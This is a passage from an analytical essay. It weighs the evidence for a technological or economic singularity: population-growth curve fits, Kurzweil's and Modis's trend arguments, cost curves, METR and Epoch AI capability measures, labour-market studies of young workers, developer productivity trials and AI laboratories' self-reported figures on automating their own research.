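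The loop broke because technology kept improving but no longer produced more people. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer interviewed in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, explains that recent population growth came mainly from falling child mortality. Once most children survive, deaths cannot fall much further. The number of children women can have also has a biological limit, but families stopped far short of it because people almost everywhere want about two.

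Ediev thinks the formula may still have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge. Its failure shows that two thousand years of good fit can't establish how long such a feedback will last, because the data contain no trace of whatever will eventually break it. The economist Javier Birchenall draws the same lesson for AI in the *Tiroler Tageszeitung* article. He thinks today's progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. To mock the opposite mistake of extrapolating decline, he extended Japan's current population decline to the whole world and calculated that the last person would disappear on 5 May 3108.

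### One history, many dates

Korotayev and Malkov show how much the date depends on the formula. They fitted two kinds of curve to estimates of world population and world output from the year 1 to 1973. The simple hyperbola is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before the curve becomes infinite, and the squared version is proportional to 1 divided by the square of that time.

| Quantity | Curve | Variation explained | Year of infinity |
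|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Simple hyperbola | 99.91% | 2014 |
| Population | Squared hyperbola | 99.63% | 2065 |
| Output | Simple hyperbola | 99.56% | 1987 |
| Output | Squared hyperbola | 99.86% | 2005 |

They joke that the best fit for output implied an "economic doomsday" on Saturday 23 July 2005. All four curves explain more than 99.5% of the variation, yet the dates they imply span 78 years. The percentages are high because population and output were tiny for most of the period and enormous at the end, so almost any curve that rises steeply at the right time will match them.

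Choosing a hyperbola also guarantees that the model will produce a date. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, makes this point in an article that Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises. He argues that a model's design determines in advance what results it can produce, and that von Foerster exploited this to get a striking result.

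Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that a single hyperbola does not fit all of history. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling roughly every 1,900 years, and then growth gradually sped up. Around 1700, population began following a much steeper hyperbola, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. That curve would have reached infinity in 2030, but the data have been dropping below it since 2000. Yakovenko therefore revised the curve to peak at 8.23 billion people in 2030. Popular Science already puts the population at about 8.3 billion, so the revised curve may also be wrong, though his World Bank figures run slightly lower than other counts.

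### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson described two million years of world output as a series of steady exponential modes, each far faster than the last. This explained much the same history without output ever becoming infinite.

| Mode | Output doubles about every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
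| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |
| A possible fourth mode | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60- to 250-fold |

Hanson counts two past jumps in growth as singularities, the arrivals of farming and industry. A forager who knew the whole history of foraging could not have predicted how fast a farming economy would grow. Each earlier mode of growth multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next one replaced it. At fifteen years per doubling, eight doublings take 120 years, so a fourth mode could plausibly arrive this century. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion, and he thinks the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human labour.

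The suggestion is weak because two jumps are too few to estimate the usual size or timing of such events. The early figures are also mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income. Yakovenko's curves support Hanson's claim that something changed abruptly with industry, since population growth quadrupled around 1700, but they show growth slowly accelerating for more than four thousand years of the farming era, not holding steady as Hanson claims.

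If growth is hyperbolic, people should have decades of warning before a singularity, because they would see growth accelerate. But if Hanson is right, growth could stay at its industrial rate until the next mode begins, so a smooth trend would be no reassurance.

### Kurzweil's law and its milestones

Kurzweil's evidence comes from technology. He argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that each advance provides better tools for making the next, so technology grows exponentially more powerful. His main example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is computing, where he thought the performance a given sum could buy was doubling roughly every year. When one kind of technology reaches its limits, he expects another to replace it and continue the trend.

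Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade. If so, it would reach twice the original rate after one decade, four times after two and 1,024 times after ten. Counting all ten years of each decade at that decade's final rate gives 20,460 years of progress. But the calculation depends entirely on the ten-year doubling, and no instrument measures a "year of progress".

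Kurzweil argued that progress in general was accelerating by pointing to the shrinking gaps between great events, from the origin of life to the internet. Some of his charts used 28 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains how he calculated the complexity each milestone added. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone followed by another after 50 years adds twice as much complexity as one with a gap of 100 years.

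The acceleration on the charts is just the crowding of milestones towards the present, and the choice of milestones can produce that by itself. People know far more about recent events than about ancient ones and tend to consider them more important. A scholar listing milestones in 1800 would also have crowded them towards 1800. Treating all milestones as equally important makes this worse, because it gives the internet the same weight as the origin of life.

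Modis thinks Kurzweil drew the wrong curve through the milestones. An exponential curve fits them about as well as an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Only the last point clearly favours the S-curve. But the two curves give very different forecasts. The exponential implied five more milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and Modis says that none of them has appeared. The S-curve puts the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

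Modis's verdict depends on what counts as a milestone. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* suggests that the one due in 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. Someone who thinks AI reached that milestone in the early 2020s could say it came later than one curve predicted and earlier than the other did. The midpoint of his S-curve also falls in 1990, the date of his last milestone, so he has no data from the half of the curve where change is supposed to slow down.

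Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a third curve to Kurzweil's list of events. His hyperbola reaches infinity around 2029, the year by which Kurzweil expected AI to match humans, but Korotayev interprets that date as the point where acceleration gives way to a slowdown. Researchers can therefore read the same events as evidence of a runaway, a gentle decline or a turning point, depending on the curve they fit and how they interpret it.

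The computing trend is easier to check than the milestones. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, on the blog Letters from Prometheus, Kurzweil's own data show that the computing power available for a given sum fell about a hundredfold short of his forecast. That is between six and seven doublings, so computing power would reach the forecast level less than seven years late if the original pace returned, and much later if it didn't. A *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* on LessWrong says that many technologies have broken his law and that he doesn't mention them.

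### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The standard S-curve is the logistic. Its growth depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains below the ceiling, as when a rumour spreads quickly until most people have heard it. Its formula is

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where e here is the constant 2.718, M is the ceiling, a is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint the 1 is negligible, and what remains is the ordinary exponential M e^(a(t − t₀)). If that exponential has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the S-curve has reached p/(1 + p).

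| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve falls short by | Doublings until the exponential hits the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

At 1% of the ceiling, nobody could tell the curves apart. At 10%, they differ by 9%, which is only slightly more than the typical error in von Foerster's fit, yet 3.3 doublings are all that remain. If the quantity doubles every two years, that takes less than seven years.

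Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, concludes from this that nature has no lasting exponentials, only S-curves seen at an early stage. That is probably true of anything physical, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. Modis argues that growth cannot seriously affect society until it has covered at least 10% of the distance to its ceiling, so any trend that already matters can grow at most about another tenfold to fourteenfold. His own chart of computer chips contradicts this. Computers already mattered to banks and armies in 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, and by 2012 the number on a chip had grown more than a millionfold.

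Several of his ceilings were also too low. He thought internet use had reached its limit at 72% of Americans and would level off, at least for a time, at around 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. More than nine in ten Americans now use the internet, and so do more than two-thirds of people worldwide. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's Poulson chip of that year had 3.1 billion, and ten years later Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion, though it is a different kind of chip. His first example, American oil production, did fall below its exponential trend in the 1950s, but shale drilling has since raised annual output to new records.

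These failures support Kurzweil's claim that a new technology can lift the limit on an old trend, but not the further claim that one always will. Early data don't show whether a trend has a limit, so a forecaster has to know something about the limits themselves, such as the size of an atom or the number of people who could buy the product.

### Nordhaus looks for symptoms

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus worked out how the economy should change in the years before growth takes off, then looked for those changes in American data.

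We can tell how easily information can replace other things by how much more of it people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people buy three times as much, they spend more on it than before, and the fastest-improving part of the economy grows in importance until it dominates the rest. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend less on it, and growth increasingly depends on the parts that barely improve. A singularity requires consumers or firms to respond in the first way.

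| Symptom | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on products whose prices fall fastest | No strong shift |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No |
| The stock of capital grows ever faster | No |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, slowly |
| Computers and software become a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly |

He extended the trends that did point towards a singularity and found that they would take about a century to reach one. The 2021 version of the paper reached the same conclusion as the original.

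These tests are more informative than a fitted curve because each could have come out the other way for a reason the model explains. But they use data from before language models existed, and national accounts record a change only after it has spread through the economy. If the next jump were as abrupt as Hanson's earlier ones, the symptoms might appear only shortly before it or not at all. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that computers up to the 2010s were not leading to explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do research.

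### Cheap energy and the promise of abundance

The abundance that Chace promises after the economic singularity depends partly on technologies other than AI, and some of them have become cheaper very quickly. The figures below come from the International Renewable Energy Agency, the research firm BloombergNEF and the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

| Technology | Earlier cost | Recent cost |
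|---|---|---|
| Electricity from new large solar plants, per kilowatt-hour | About $0.42 (2010) | $0.043 (2024) |
| Lithium-ion battery packs, per kilowatt-hour of storage | Over $1,000 (2010) | $108 (2025) |
| Sequencing a human genome | About $95 million (2001) | About $525 (2022) |

Forecasters use two simple rules to predict the cost of a technology. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels, the fall is about 20% per doubling. If cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law gives a fall of about 11% a year, so the two rules give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at that pace.

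Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested the first rule on 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They made forecasts from many points in the past, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened. The trends were real, but costs fluctuated around them, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast in a way they could calculate. Such a forecast should therefore give a range that widens with time rather than a single date.

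Even this modest method has beaten expert judgement. Distrusting an exponential trend can lead to errors as large as those from extending it for ever. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for the 2010s. The average projection had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

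The cost of DNA sequencing shows how such a trend can change speed. It halved about every year and a half between 2001 and 2007, then about every five months until 2011 as new machines replaced the old method. Between 2015 and 2022 it halved only about every five years. Anyone who extended the 2007–2011 trend would have expected sequencing a genome to cost less than a cent by 2022.

Wright's law also limits how close to free solar power can get, though it can still become very cheap. Ten more doublings of cumulative production would cut the cost of panels by almost 90%, but would require about a thousand times as many panels as the world has ever made. The world had installed roughly two terawatts by the end of 2024. A thousand times that would generate many times more energy than humanity uses, so demand would run out long before the tenth doubling. The cost of electricity also includes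 land, cables, installation and storage.

Housing hasn't followed these curves. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in fourteen rich countries since 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly flat until the mid-twentieth century and then rose strongly. About 80% of the rise since the Second World War came from land prices, not building costs. Even if robots built houses for free, London would have no more land, though cheap transport or looser planning rules could help.

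Care has become more expensive for a different reason. A nurse can look after about as many patients as decades ago, but hospitals have to compete for staff with industries where productivity and wages have risen. If robots could do most of the work, care could get cheaper as machines do. Care can therefore become abundant only after the economic singularity, whereas cheap solar power is arriving without it. Land would stay scarce either way, and it is the item most likely to make a basic income buy less than Chace hopes.

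### AI's own trends

METR, where Cunningham works, publishes the measure of AI progress that people extrapolate most often, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

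| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 (release) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 (release) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (release) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test) | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the source of the GPT-5 figure, estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected an assumption in its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

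If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. That would take about 10 months at 89 days per doubling, or about 22 months at 196 days. The faster pace comes from a shorter, more recent stretch of data, so using it means assuming that whatever sped up progress will continue.

METR can no longer check this, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The published curve would look much the same whether the true one steepened or flattened beyond that point. METR could fix this with longer tasks, but those are expensive to build and time because someone has to spend weeks doing each one.

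An AI system with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure also doesn't mean that the system can replace someone for two working days. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is shorter. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way of scoring the result, while much paid work has neither.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests and adds new ones so that it doesn't run out of hard tasks. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The pace has been roughly steady since then, so the acceleration looks more like a single change of slope than a hyperbola.

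But the index is an artificial scale, so a straight line on it could correspond to exponential growth in engineers' speed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point makes engineers 9% faster. At that rate, a gain of 15 points a year would multiply their speed by 3.6 every year. If each point added only 1%, the same trend would raise their speed by 16% a year. Whether the trend leads to an explosion therefore depends on how much speed each point adds, which the index doesn't measure.

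The evidence for an economic singularity lacks data on how the cost of using machines compares with the cost of employing people across all paid work. Neither METR nor Epoch measures whether a machine can clean a hotel room, or whether it does a task more cheaply than a person when the cost of checking the result is included. For the technological singularity, we would need to know how much of AI's improvement was caused by AI itself. Developers have spent far more on chips and researchers every year, so scores would have risen even if AI had contributed nothing to its own development. If scores kept rising at the same pace after that spending levelled off, that would be much better evidence of a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

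## Evidence from jobs, firms and AI laboratories

Payroll records should show whether machines are starting to replace people, and the companies that build AI should be the first to notice if it is starting to speed up its own development. Figures now exist on both. Those from the AI companies are much more dramatic than those from the rest of the economy, but the companies produced most of their figures themselves.

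### The 47% estimate

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, is the best-known attempt to count the jobs that machines could take. It estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk (a probability above 70%) of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then extended these judgements to 702 occupations by comparing how much dexterity, originality, persuasion and similar abilities each required.

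Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could technically do, but many readers took their number as a forecast of job losses. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out that people with the same job title do different things, and that most of them do some tasks that are hard for machines. Using the tasks that individual workers reported, they estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

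The United States now has roughly 20 million more jobs than it did in 2013, and unemployment has fallen from above 7% to about 4%. The paper's two-decade forecast period isn't over, but some of its details already look wrong. The paper gave developers of application software about a 4% chance of automation, but software is now the field that AI has changed most.

Researchers now usually rate an occupation's *exposure* to AI, meaning how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up. AI may replace workers in a highly exposed occupation, or it may make them so productive that firms want more of them.

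### What the unemployment rate misses

American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). Layoffs are rare. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since May 1969, according to Khaleej Times' *US weekly jobless claims drop to more than 57-year low* (2026), though the Thanksgiving holiday can distort that week's count. Hiring has been weaker, with employers adding an average of only 48,000 jobs a month over the twelve months before October.

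Anthropic's leaders disagree about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, sets out McCrory's case. Unemployment has risen no faster among workers whose tasks are often automated with Claude than among other workers. No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Claude. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

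McCrory works for a company that sells AI, and he relies on its data about how customers use Claude. But the unemployment figures come from the government, and his conclusion contradicts his chief executive. A more serious problem is that official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in any occupation, so McCrory's comparison would largely miss people whom firms had stopped hiring.

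Recent graduates are doing worse than the average worker. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put their unemployment rate at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Of those with jobs, 42% were underemployed, meaning that their work didn't usually require a degree. For decades before the pandemic, recent graduates were usually less likely than other workers to be unemployed. But the prospects of the class of 2026 improved during the year. Employers surveyed in autumn planned to hire 2.4% fewer new graduates, while those surveyed in spring planned to hire 5.6% more.

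### A gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

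Overall, they found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations.

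About half of this gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment in the age group fell by only 2%. Workers under 26 also make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations, so an 11% fall there removes about six of every thousand jobs in the sample. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in unemployment statistics.

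The pattern of the decline gives some reason to suspect AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it as an assistant. In the second group, employment rose slightly for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept widening.

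Firms have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay has barely changed in response, though the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. One way to test other explanations is to compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how much worse young workers did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

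| Compared among occupations with similar | Shortfall in young workers' employment growth |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Use of remote work | 15 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points |
| All three of these | 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, and that difference is hard to interpret. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, AI accounts for at most the smaller figures. But if AI replaces exactly what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

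The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. By November 2022 they were back at their 2018 and 2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, but the gap widened by another 17 or 18 points.

The mismatch with national data is more worrying. Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed occupations was 13 points at the ADP firms but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a shortfall of 5.5 points to a gain of 1 point, which rules out a shortfall near 13 points. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the typical firm and employ more people in exposed jobs, so they may have cut their hiring of young people earlier or more sharply than others. The 19% figure is good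 evidence about these firms, but the national gap is probably smaller.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work is the main rival explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Fortune (2026) reported its finding that the share of new hires going to people early in their careers had fallen roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Working from home could have caused this fall because beginners are harder to train and supervise at a distance.

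Occupations that are exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to it. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their finding. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that junior hiring started to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

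But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed on-site jobs, such as bank tellers and receptionists, also did worse than those in less exposed on-site jobs. Remote work cannot easily explain that difference. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. The two teams may disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data. The gap between more and less exposed jobs has also kept widening since the great shift to remote work ended.

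The two explanations may both be right. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior office jobs into routine tasks that people could assign in writing, which made those tasks easy to automate. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* calls for detailed data on which workplaces actually use AI, because ratings of jobs' exposure to AI alone cannot separate the two causes. AI most likely explains some of the fall in junior hiring, especially since 2024, but nobody knows how much.

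### Does AI make people work faster?

In early randomized trials, AI cut the time programmers took on isolated tasks by about a fifth to a half. METR ran a more realistic trial in 2025, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

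METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, used newer tools and got a different result. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. Many developers also withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true saving was likely to be larger.

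The 2025 result describes tools that are now out of date. But if experienced people can think they are working 20% faster when they are working more slowly, surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them are weak evidence.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a company's records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

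The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, but some of that increase would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with experience.

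The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional pull requests were mostly new features and bug fixes. This suggests that developers, who all knew the target, didn't reach it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the extra code.

The company had an unusually modern outlook and put no limit on AI spending, so its results are closer to the best case than to the average. Adopting AI raised output by about 12% in older code, compared with 44% in newer projects. Spending on the main AI tool rose from under $2 to about $19 per pull request, or from $42 to $856 a month per developer, which is still very little compared with an engineer's salary.

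Reviewers had trouble keeping up, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people checking them rose by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, but reversals are a crude measure and would miss code that becomes hard to maintain later.

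The company had machines do some of the checking that, Narayanan argues, unreliable AI leaves entirely to people, and so far nothing obvious has gone wrong. It also didn't need fewer people to write code. Total output tripled while output per developer doubled, so the number of contributors must have grown by roughly half, though some were managers who had previously written little code.

### From more code to more products

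*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happens between writing code and releasing a product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: those that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task alone.

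| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage as a combination of the output of the stage before and human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is 0.25, which makes them strong complements, like the tasks in Korinek and Suh's model. If both matter equally, the output of a stage is

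output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the code coming in and H is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. If C doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if C becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. If that output then passes through another stage of the same kind, the final gain is 10%. The real gains are larger than in this example because newer agents also help with the later stages.

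New applications also need customers. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge. However, total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites, and a growing share had almost no users. The additional applications may be poor, or customers may need longer to discover them. The study excludes software that firms build for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit.

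Business surveys show a similar pattern across the economy. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said in August that they were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates. The US Census Bureau surveys a broader range of businesses, and the share using AI at all rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A corner shop and a bank count equally in the Census figure, so it is lower than the share of workers who use AI, which studies put at close to half.

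Firms gain little from faster programmers until they also speed up checking, management and sales. More output per worker can therefore take years to become more output for the economy.

### Inside the AI laboratories

Almost all the figures on how far AI has automated its own development come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

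Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings, and a model might overrate work by another version of itself. If the rating model or its instructions changed between February and August, part of the rise could also not be real, although a jump from under 1% to 26% is too large to be a rounding error. An outside team with access to the same records could check both possibilities.

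Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is compatible with the index. If people did as much as before and the 26% of research that Claude leads came on top, total research would rise by about 35%, well short of double. Claude's help with work it doesn't lead would add to the gain, but some of the work it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have considered worth doing.

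OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Such a system can be very useful, but it cannot yet run the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion requires.

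Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research projects intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the resulting papers and rejected both. Using GPT-5.6 Sol for one of the questions gave a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the agents had no difficulty with the engineering, which Anthropic measures in lines of code, but failed at the work that determines whether research is worth publishing.

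### Why the two sets of figures differ

The laboratories' figures suggest a much larger effect on work than labour-market data show, partly because the two measure different things. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much more work gets done. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI produced about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, yet output per developer had only doubled, and AI may have caused less than half of that increase. Similarly, Claude can write 80% of Anthropic's code without making its research five times as fast.

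AI companies also have the advantages that make AI research easy to automate early, while hospitals and builders have few of them. The company that He and colleagues studied is somewhere between an AI laboratory and an ordinary business, and its results also fall between those of the two.

The evidence also differs in quality. Payroll records, which have to be accurate for tax purposes, count people whom employers paid, and outside economists analysed them. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its index. The independent studies support its claim that AI now does much of the programming, but not the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported.

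### What the figures can tell apart

Three accounts of the future imply different labour markets in the meantime: Chace's avalanche claim, the ordinary technological change that Narayanan expects, and gradual displacement, in which machines take over one occupation after another and joblessness builds up.

| | Avalanche claim | Gradual displacement | Ordinary change | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
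| Unemployment | Low until just before the collapse | Rises year by year | No lasting rise | 4.1% and steady |
| Exposed occupations | People leave for other jobs | Shrink one after another | Some shrink, some grow | Fewer young workers at ADP firms, more older ones |
| Moves between jobs | More and more frequent | More layoffs | No strong trend | Hiring and departures both down |
| Final output | Surges once agents need no supervision | Rises as machines replace staff | Rises slowly | Up much less than the amount of code |

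The figures most weaken the case for fast displacement. If AI were already replacing white-collar workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations would not have grown by 4%. Amodei's May 2025 warning of 10–20% unemployment within five years could still come true, but the national figures show no sign of it yet. Slower displacement, starting with beginners and moving up, fits the payroll data quite well. If that is happening, the gap should spread to people in their thirties. So far Brynjolfsson and colleagues find only small differences among workers aged 26 to 30 and no lasting ones among older groups.

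The evidence also fits ordinary technological change. Earlier technologies reduced hiring in some occupations while total employment grew, and the gap between code written and software released is what one would expect if Narayanan's argument is right.

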